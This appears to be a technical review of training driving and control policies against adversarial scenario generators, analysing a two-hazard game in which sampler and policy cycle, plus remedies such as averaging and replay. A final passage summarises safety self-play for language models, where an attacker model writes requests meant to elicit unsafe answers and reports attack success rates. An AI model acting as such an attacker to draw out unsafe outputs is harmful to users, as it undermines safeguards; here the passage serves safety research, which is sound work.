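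The test is limited by what the expert can do, though. The expert responds to threats by braking or accelerating, while its steering follows the planned lane. The test therefore counts a hazard as unsolvable if a driver could escape it only by swerving. Fine-tuning makes the generator less likely to produce such hazards, so the agent gets less practice at swerving.

### What each change contributed

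Mei and colleagues tested the trained agents on 98 held-out scenes. The last column shows how many training steps it took for the crash rate in recorded traffic to fall below 16%.

| Attacks | Choice of scene | Crash rate in recorded traffic | Crash rate under attack | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uniform | 18.7% | 40.3% | Not reached |
| Original generator | Uniform | 16.0% | 35.8% | 950,000 |
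| Solvable | Uniform | 14.8% | 33.3% | 693,000 |
| Solvable | Fixed difficulty scores | 14.7% | 35.5% | 876,000 |
| Solvable | Agent's past results | 14.9% | 35.0% | 913,000 |
| Solvable | Predicted success | 11.8% | 31.4% | 564,000 |

The full system needed 40.6% fewer steps than the original generator with uniform sampling. That figure excludes the preparation, which is considerable because the predictor needs results from policies saved during earlier training.

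In recorded traffic, the new sampler accounted for most of the improvement, cutting the crash rate by three percentage points. Under attack it cut the rate by only 1.9 points, less than the standard deviation of 3.5 points across individual runs. The evidence that the sampler speeds up training and helps in ordinary traffic is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps against attacks.

Sampling scenarios by the agent's past results did no better than uniform sampling, and training took longer. Mei and colleagues attribute this to past results describing earlier versions of the policy. Noise may be just as important, since a recent failure rate is based on only a few episodes. The predictor avoids both problems by assessing the current policy and pooling evidence across scenarios.

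No run scored the library once and kept those scores, and none varied the 25,000-step interval, so the experiments don't measure the value of re-scoring itself. No run paired the new sampler with the original generator either, the combination in which unsolvable scenarios should do the most harm.

### Other ways to refresh the scenarios

*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) updates its attacks in rounds. In each round, the current policy first drives through a batch of scenes in ordinary simulated traffic. The system uses the times to collision to identify which other vehicles matter most, then steers a frozen traffic model so that those vehicles cause a crash. The policy trains on the results, and the system analyses the new policy in the next round. The method also raises $\eta$, which controls how aggressive the attacks are, from round to round.

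In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) use the agent's latest drives, as Zhang and colleagues do, but also control how aggressive the attacks are. They fine-tune two copies of a traffic model, one for realistic driving and one for causing collisions, and take a weighted average of their parameters. During the agent's training, they shift the weight towards the collision-causing copy and make attacks more frequent.

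*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of a failure before generating new scenarios. It records which parts of the camera image influenced the policy, how uncertain the policy was and how abruptly its steering changed. A vision-language model turns this record into a diagnosis, such as braking too late for a car on the wrong side of the road, and a language model plans new scenarios that provoke the same mistake. The system then retrains the policy on these scenarios and the original data, and diagnoses the new policy.

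The systems differ in how often they refresh the attacks, but only one study included a comparison with attacks that stayed fixed.

| Study | What changes, and when | Compared with attacks that were not updated? | Old attacks run again after retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A new attack every episode | Yes, with attacks fixed before training | No |
| Mei and colleagues | New attacks in up to 90% of episodes; new scores every 25,000 steps | No | Some recur in training; no separate test |
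| Guo and colleagues | New attacks every round | No | Tuning scenes tested again after fine-tuning |
| Nie and colleagues | New attacks in 10% of episodes, rising to 90% by mid-training | No | No |
| Do and colleagues | New diagnoses and scenarios after each retraining | No | Two examples, both corrected |

Do and colleagues give two examples of the policy's behaviour. Before retraining, it kept accelerating towards a wrong-way car and braked only at the last moment. Afterwards, it released the throttle and braked early. These examples show improvement only on failures that the training had just targeted. None of the five studies tests whether such a fix lasts through later rounds of training aimed at other weaknesses.

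Zhang and colleagues, Mei and colleagues, and Nie and colleagues test their final agents in recorded traffic. These tests would show whether learning to survive attacks had made an agent worse at ordinary driving, but not whether it had learned to handle cut-ins and later lost the skill while training on something else.

### The gap between tuning and held-out scenarios

Guo and colleagues measured how much of the improvement carries over to new scenes. They used their attacks to tune a rule-based driving policy, then tested it on the tuning scenes and on held-out scenes, both from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. On the tuning scenes, the failure rate fell by 100% with $\eta$ at 1 and by 43% with $\eta$ at 2. On the held-out scenes, it fell by between 30% and 37.5%.

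Under the gentler attacks, the tuned policy no longer failed in any of the tuning scenes, but in new scenes it still failed at 62.5% to 70% of the original rate. A trainer who checked only the tuning scenes would miss these remaining failures, and a sampler that drew only on the tuning failures would have nothing left to sample.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Guo and colleagues ran a grid search on the tuning scenes, so part of the gap may come from settings chosen to suit those scenes. The percentages may also be based on only a few failures, since a drop from eight failures to five, for example, is a 37.5% reduction.

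The driving style also changed. Mean acceleration rose by 27% on the tuning scenes at the gentler setting but fell by 98% and 131% on the held-out scenes at the two settings. If the measure counts braking as negative, the 131% fall means the car went from speeding up on average to slowing down. Guo and colleagues interpret these changes as sharper evasive manoeuvres against familiar threats and more caution in unfamiliar places.

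A driving policy can reduce collisions by becoming more cautious, without getting better at handling hazards. Nie and colleagues found a clear case of this in an agent trained on attacks built by simple rules. In recorded traffic it had the lowest collision rate of their four agents, 13% compared with 23% for an agent trained without attacks. But it drove a third more slowly and completed 63% of its route on average, compared with 72%. Some of the improvement that Guo and colleagues found on held-out scenes could also come from caution, and measuring progress along the route would help show whether it does.

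### Failures the generator did not produce

The attacks in the held-out scenes come from the same generator used in training, so the reduction of 30% to 37.5% applies to familiar kinds of attack in new scenes. The experiment doesn't measure the benefit for hazards that the generator can't produce, and there is little reason to expect it to be as large. If a generator could reproduce 60% of the failures that a car would have on the road, and training cut those by 35%, total failures would fall by only 21% unless training also reduced the other failures.

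Nie and colleagues provide some evidence on how far the skills carry over. They tested agents trained with three generators on attacks from all three. The table, calculated from their results, gives the reduction in collision rate compared with an agent trained only on recorded traffic.

| Attacks in training | Tested on the steerable generator's attacks | Tested on the 2023 generator's attacks | Tested on rule-based attacks |
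|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable generator | 30% | 32% | 28% |
| Generator of Zhang and colleagues | 16% | 34% | 16% |
| Simple rules | 25% | 23% | 36% |

The agent trained with the 2023 generator lost about half its advantage when the attacks came from other sources, even though that generator had kept adapting to it throughout training. Continually adapting the attacks to an agent therefore doesn't stop it from specialising in one generator's style. The agent trained with the steerable generator kept nearly all of its advantage. Nie and colleagues credit the wide range of aggressiveness in its training. This is plausible, but they did not train an agent with the same generator at a constant level of aggressiveness for comparison.

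The results from Do and colleagues are harder to interpret. Average success rates across four driving systems rose from 22–37% to 86–93%, well above the rates achieved with two rival generators. The test pool combined critical scenarios from all three methods, so some came from SPHINX. If any of those scenarios were also in its training data, the scores are more comparable to the tuning results of Guo and colleagues than to their held-out results. Separate success rates for each generator's scenarios would help to settle this.

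A test with several generators still covers only what they have in common. All the attacks in the table come from other vehicles. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their work leaves out pedestrians and cyclists and that 500 scenes can't cover every accident. Refreshing the attacks more often would not add the missing hazards, because the traffic model used to generate the attacks limits what they can contain. The missing hazards have to come from another source, such as a second generator, natural driving data or a person who writes them by hand.

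Checking whether old failures have returned would be much easier. An attack is only a recorded path for another car, so a trainer could keep all of the roughly 12,000 attacks a run produces. Replaying a random 500 of them would add about 4% to the simulation for each saved version of the policy.

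## Cycling between the sampler and the policy

Replaying old attacks can show that a failure has come back. If failures keep coming back, the sampler and the policy may be cycling. In a cycle, the sampler concentrates on hazard A, and the policy learns to handle A but gets worse at B. The sampler then moves to B, and the policy forgets how to handle A. A game with two hazards is enough to show when this happens and what stops it.

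### The two-hazard game

Suppose a policy has a fixed amount of care to divide between hazards A and B. It puts a share $x$ on A and $1-x$ on B, and it fails with probability $1-x$ in A and $x$ in B. The sampler draws A with probability $y$ and B otherwise, so the failure rate in training is

$$F(x,y) = y(1-x) + (1-y)x = x + y - 2xy.$$

The policy changes $x$ to lower this rate, and the sampler changes $y$ to raise it. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

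$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1(2y-1), \qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.1(1-2x).$$

The policy shifts care towards A whenever A makes up more than half of the episodes. The sampler shifts towards A whenever the policy gives A less than half of its care. Neither shifts when both shares are one half ($x = y = \tfrac12$), and the policy then fails half the time in each hazard.

To see what happens elsewhere, write $u = x - \tfrac12$ and $v = y - \tfrac12$. The updates become $u \leftarrow u + 0.2v$ and $v \leftarrow v - 0.2u$, and squaring and adding them gives

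$$u_{\text{new}}^2 + v_{\text{new}}^2 = 1.04\,(u^2 + v^2).$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the centre by $\sqrt{1.04}$, an increase of about 2%. It also turns the pair by 11.3° around the centre, so a full turn takes about 32 steps.

The pair starts at $x = 0.6$ and $y = 0.5$. The policy's share of care on A falls from 60% to 36% after 16 steps, then reaches 69% after 32, which is more lopsided than at the start. The pair's distance from the centre passes 0.5 just after step 82, and at step 86 the sampler reaches its limit and draws only A. If both values have to stay between 0 and 1, the pair then keeps circling along the edges, and the policy completely neglects each hazard once per cycle.

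A trainer could easily miss this cycle. If the two hazards are equally common in the world, the natural failure rate is $\tfrac12(1-x) + \tfrac12 x$, which is 50% at every step. The failure rate in the training batches swings between roughly 20% and 80%, which looks like a run that repeatedly comes close to succeeding. Only separate failure rates for A and B show the cycle.

### How the speeds matter

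If the policy takes steps of size $a$ and the sampler takes steps of size $b$, the distance from the centre grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+4ab}$ per step, after we rescale the axes to account for the different step sizes. The swings in $x$ are $\sqrt{a/b}$ times as large as those in $y$. The table compares several choices of $a$ and $b$ near the centre.

| Policy step | Sampler step | Order of updates | Change in distance per step | Steps per turn | Swing in $x$ relative to $y$ |
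|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Together | +2.0% | 32 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Together | +0.5% | 63 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | Together | +2.0% | 32 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | Together | +2.0% | 32 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Policy first, then sampler | 0 | 31 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Together, each using the other's predicted next position | −1.9% | 31 | 1 |

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. Making the sampler faster than the policy doesn't reverse it either, but it shifts most of the oscillation to the sampler. With a policy step of 0.01 and a sampler step of 1, the sampler soon swings from one hazard to the other and back, while $x$ stays within about 0.06 of one half. With the step sizes swapped, $x$ swings between 0 and 1 and the sampler hardly moves.

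At one extreme, the sampler always finds the current worst hazard and pushes the policy towards $x = \tfrac12$ from either side. The policy overshoots by at most one step, so smaller steps bring it as close to $\tfrac12$ as desired. CeSoR's convergence proof assumes this situation, with a policy that learns more slowly than the sampler.

At the other extreme, the trainer freezes the proposal and trains the policy until it has fully adapted. If the proposal favours A even slightly, the best response is $x = 1$, which fails in every B episode. The sampler then moves to B, and the next round produces $x = 0$. Collecting failures, retraining until they are gone and then collecting new ones follows this schedule, which is the worst one when two hazards compete.

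The table's last two rows concern anticipation. With perfect predictions, Wen and colleagues' look-ahead sampler would behave as in the row where the policy moves first. The cycles would stop growing, but the sampler and the policy would keep circling. They spiral inwards only if the policy also anticipates the sampler.

### Removing the trade-off

All this depends on the assumption that care for A comes at the expense of B. Suppose instead that the policy has separate skills $x_A$ and $x_B$, and fails with probability $1-x_A$ in A and $1-x_B$ in B. The policy's updates are then

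$$x_A \leftarrow x_A + 0.1y, \qquad x_B \leftarrow x_B + 0.1(1-y).$$

Neither skill ever goes down. Starting from 0.6 and 0.4, with the sampler moving as before, both reach 1 by the eleventh step, which leaves no failures to sample. Until then, the sampler may still favour one hazard and then the other.

Forgetting can bring the trade-off back, even in a policy with enough capacity for both hazards. Suppose practice on one hazard also erodes the other skill at a rate $k$:

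$$x_A \leftarrow x_A + 0.1y - k(1-y),$$
$$x_B \leftarrow x_B + 0.1(1-y) - ky.$$

The sum of the two skills changes by $0.1 - k$ at each step. If $k = 0.1$, a gain in one skill comes with an equal loss in the other, and the model is the same as the original game when the skills initially sum to 1. If $k = 0.05$, both skills can reach 1, and they stay there as long as each hazard gets at least a third of the episodes. If a hazard gets less than a third, the skill for handling it starts to decay.

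So the question for a real policy is how much of one skill it loses while practising another. When He and colleagues fine-tuned a robot policy, it improved in two groups of tasks and got worse in two others, so the loss can be substantial. But they fine-tuned it only once, so their experiment could not show a cycle.

### Importance weights

Exact importance weights also prevent the cycle, for a different reason. Suppose 60% of natural episodes are in A and 40% are in B. With exact weights, the policy minimises $0.6(1-x) + 0.4x$ on average, whatever the sampler draws. Its share of care on A, $x$, rises by 0.02 a step, from 0.6 to 1 in 20 steps, and stays there. The cycle cannot form because the sampler no longer influences the policy's average direction, even though the policy still influences the sampler. OFFER's convergence proof relies on the same independence.

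The final policy is stable, but it fails every time in B. This gives the lowest average failure rate it can achieve, but no protection against the rarer hazard. A trainer who wants that protection has to change the objective, for example to the CVaR of natural returns. This doesn't make the objective depend on the sampler again, because the tail of the returns depends only on the policy and the natural distribution.

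If the trainer leaves the weights out of the policy update, as RoML does, the objective is again that of the two-hazard game. Clipping can have the same effect. When hazards are as rare as in the earlier worked example, clipping sets nearly every weight to 0.2, so the policy updates are those of the original game with steps a fifth as large. A turn then takes about 70 steps, and the distance grows by 0.4% per step.

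The weights also matter in the sampler's own refit. When the hazards are equally common, the target of a weighted CEM refit is $y = 1-x$, the ideal proposal for the current policy. Even if the refit lags one batch behind and the policy trains without weights, the sampler and policy still settle, and their distance from the centre soon shrinks by about 28% per step. The new proposal depends only on the current failure rates, so past imbalances don't accumulate.

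An unweighted refit is different because it starts from whatever the old proposal drew:

$$y \leftarrow \frac{y(1-x)}{y(1-x) + (1-y)x}.$$

If the old proposal favoured A, the new one still does unless the failure rates outweigh that preference. Near the centre, the sampler and policy now spiral outwards, with their distance from the centre growing by 9.5% per step, and complete a turn in 15 steps.

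RoML refits its sampler with weights, so it should settle as long as those weights are nearly exact. CeSoR clips its weights, and if two rare hazards competed directly, its refit would be almost unweighted, because the reference samples would carry only about 2% of the total weight. CeSoR could therefore cycle in principle, but none of its benchmarks contains such a pair of hazards.

### Adversaries that learn alongside the policy

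The best-studied relatives of this game replace the sampler with a second learner. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots against an adversary that pushes on their bodies at every time step. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, and the robot trains without importance weights, so its objective depends on what the adversary does. The robot learns for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary learns against a frozen robot, and the cycle repeats. Pinto and colleagues chose a learning adversary because a robot could overfit to a fixed one.

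"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" reports training 50 policies per task, for 500 iterations in most tasks. In tests without an adversary, the best policy trained against an adversary beat the best one trained without one on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and on the two-legged Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418). The best policies were about equal on the one-legged Hopper, a swimming robot and a pendulum-balancing task. The paper reports no cycling, but comparing final returns would not reveal it. It does warn that very strong adversarial forces make learning unstable.

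Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the instability in linear-quadratic control, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. In their main example, the state is a single number that grows 2.7-fold at each step unless a controller counteracts it, and an adversary applies a disturbance proportional to the state. They started from a controller that kept the system stable without a disturbance. As soon as the adversary trained against this controller, the disturbance grew until the system became unstable.

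They then started from a controller that could withstand the worst disturbance, and gave the adversary and the controller 100 updates each in turn. The adversary found its best disturbance without trouble, but the controller, training against that frozen disturbance, then moved directly towards instability. The objective penalises the adversary for the size of its disturbance and counts that penalty in the controller's favour, so a controller facing a frozen disturbance can improve its score without limit by letting the state grow.

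Zhang, Hu and Başar's remedy is to solve the adversary's problem completely before each step of the controller. They prove that, if the controller's steps are small enough, this converges to the best robust controller from any initial controller that withstands the worst disturbance, with error shrinking in proportion to one over the number of steps. Like the two-hazard game, this result supports updating the policy slowly and the sampler quickly. In simulations, updating the controller and adversary simultaneously, one step each, also mostly worked from such a start. However, the failures they found were runaway divergence, and they observed no cycles.

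Other researchers attribute instability to adversaries that learn too quickly. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), an adversary can converge before the policy does, which makes disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller.

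These findings are compatible with the convergence proof, which assumes a policy that already survives the worst disturbance. In the two-hazard game, the policy always learns something by practicing on the worst hazard. If the policy could not survive some hazards, a faster sampler would only find them sooner, so it makes more sense to limit the adversary's strength than its speed. *Taming the Adversary* limits strength by scoring the adversary on the damage it causes relative to the squared size of its disturbances.

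Changes to the policy's training can also make joint training steadier. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) makes the policy more averse to risk and regularises its critic. On four simulated control tasks with five random seeds each, its results varied less between runs than those of rival methods, and on several tasks its policies were more robust. The evaluation froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. This is a good way to find remaining weaknesses, but it can't show whether the policy could handle them earlier in training.

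### Training against several adversaries

A policy can do well against the adversary it trained with and still be fragile. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction. The two-hazard trade-off arises here because the robot doesn't know which wind is coming.

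The researchers tested this by swapping adversaries between training runs. Policies trained with one adversary scored well against their own and far worse against those from other runs. Policies trained with three adversaries, one picked at random for each episode, scored well against all the adversaries. The next table gives average returns when they changed the friction of individual body parts, a change none of the policies had met in training. The last row is for policies trained on random masses and frictions instead of adversaries.

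| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random masses and frictions | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Using three adversaries instead of one helped a lot on Hopper, modestly on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on the four-legged Ant. With more than three, returns on Hopper began to fall. Vinitsky and colleagues think this may be because each adversary in a larger population got less training, since the total amount of simulation stayed the same.

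They acknowledge that they have no good theory of why populations help. The two-hazard game suggests that populations don't help by preventing cycles. All the samplers would receive the same gradient, $1-2x$, and move together, so their average would follow the same spiral as a single sampler. A population can help only if its members settle on different hazards, which is possible when each adversary is a neural network with many local optima. A population also doesn't preserve old hazards, because every member keeps adapting to the current policy. The swaps show overfitting to one adversary, which is a different problem from returning to old mistakes.

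### Where cycles have been observed

Cycles are well established in games between two learners. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, ran plain gradient self-play on rock-paper-scissors for 5,000 steps, and the final strategies had an exploitability of 1.999 out of a maximum of 2. In the Coin Game, a simple video game for two players, plain self-play with neural networks also oscillated.

Results in board games were more mixed. Savcı froze each trained player and measured how often a newly trained opponent could beat it. In Animal Shogi, a small variant of Japanese chess, that rate fell steadily from 52% to 28% during plain self-play, with no sign of a cycle. In Connect Four and Othello, it stayed above 80% throughout training. Savcı interprets this as the same failure to converge, but a player that is learning slowly would produce the same curve.

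For samplers that choose training contexts, cycling remains a conjecture. Work on CeSoR, RoML and the driving systems has not reported it, and few of their experiments could have detected it. Testing for it would require saving the policy every ten batches and running each saved version on the same 200 contexts, chosen to cover every hazard the sampler has favoured. For a CeSoR run on the driving game, which uses 500 batches of 400 episodes, this would add 5% to the 200,000 training episodes. If there were a cycle, failure rates would rise and fall repeatedly, with the rate for one hazard peaking when the rate for another was low. If the policy had instead lost a skill once and never recovered it, the failure rate would show a single rise.

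### Averaging policies

The oldest remedy is to average over the whole run instead of keeping the last policy. This works in the two-hazard game because each sampler update changes $v$ by $-0.2u$. Until either value reaches its limit, the average of $u$ over $N$ steps is therefore exactly $(v_0 - v_N)/(0.2N)$. Since $|v|$ can't exceed one half, this average shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. Over the first 82 steps, $x$ ranges from 0.02 to 0.85 but averages 0.486. An agent that picks one of its saved policies at random before each episode would fail about 51% of the time in A and 49% in B.

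The classical version of this result is about fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly plays its best response to the other's average past behaviour. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, those averages converge to an equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that the last checkpoint of self-play in such games is generally the worst one to report.

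The guarantee doesn't hold outside zero-sum games. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) cites Lloyd Shapley's 1964 proof that fictitious play doesn't always converge, and identifies stable cycles, which nearby learners keep following. The game between the sampler and an unweighted policy is zero-sum if the sampler is rewarded only for lowering the policy's return, but not if it is also rewarded for variety or for picking solvable tasks.

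Averaging also has practical drawbacks. Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not average their behaviour, so the trainer has to store many policies or train another network to imitate them. And if one policy could learn to handle both hazards, a mixture of old versions would only bring back their failures.

Savcı keeps a single policy and pulls it towards its running average at each update. In the two-hazard game, pulling both sides 5% of the way would shrink their swings around the average by about 3% per step. The pull cut the new opponents' win rate from 79% to 43% in Connect Four and from 94% to 55% in Othello. In Animal Shogi, where plain self-play was already converging, it raised the rate from 25% to 43%. A trainer should therefore check that training is cycling before adding the pull.

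The running average can also lag too far behind the current policy. None of 40 Coin Game runs collapsed into an easily beaten policy when the average moved 1% of the way to the current policy at each update, but 75% did when it moved only 0.125% of the way. Pulling the policy towards a periodically renewed snapshot instead had the same problem. No runs collapsed when the snapshot was renewed every 100 updates, but 55% did when it was renewed every 800.

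### Keeping old hazards in training

Replaying old hazards is the natural remedy for forgetting. In the version of the game with $k = 0.05$, replay can keep each hazard's share of episodes above the one third that its skill requires. It does not stop the cycling when the hazards truly compete. If half of the policy's episodes in the original game came from a running average of the sampler's past proposals, the sampler and policy would cycle more slowly but still spiral outwards, because the old proposals are stale.

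The most direct test for forgetting comes from language models trained for safety by self-play, where an attacker writes requests meant to draw out unsafe answers and a defender learns to respond safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the defender is safe against every request if training reaches an equilibrium, which it can't do if the two models keep cycling. Joint training improved safety by a further 17.33% over training on a fixed set of attacks, to which the defender overfitted. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) replays earlier attacks, favouring those that still succeed or whose current effect is uncertain, and gradually discounts old results because the defender has changed since. In tests that paired attackers and defenders from different rounds, attackers succeeded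 1.56% to 3.44% of the time against the defender of their own round and at most 1.88% of the time against later defenders. This is good evidence that the defender neither cycled nor forgot, although the comparison between rounds doesn't by itself show that replay was the reason.

For a hazard sampler, the main drawback of replay is the number of episodes it uses. Suppose practice on one hazard builds skill on it twice as fast as it erodes skill on each of the others. Each hazard then needs at least a third of the episodes to keep its skill from decaying. Two hazards leave a third of the episodes free, and three leave none. With four, no division of the episodes maintains every skill, so the policy again faces a trade-off that replay can't remove.
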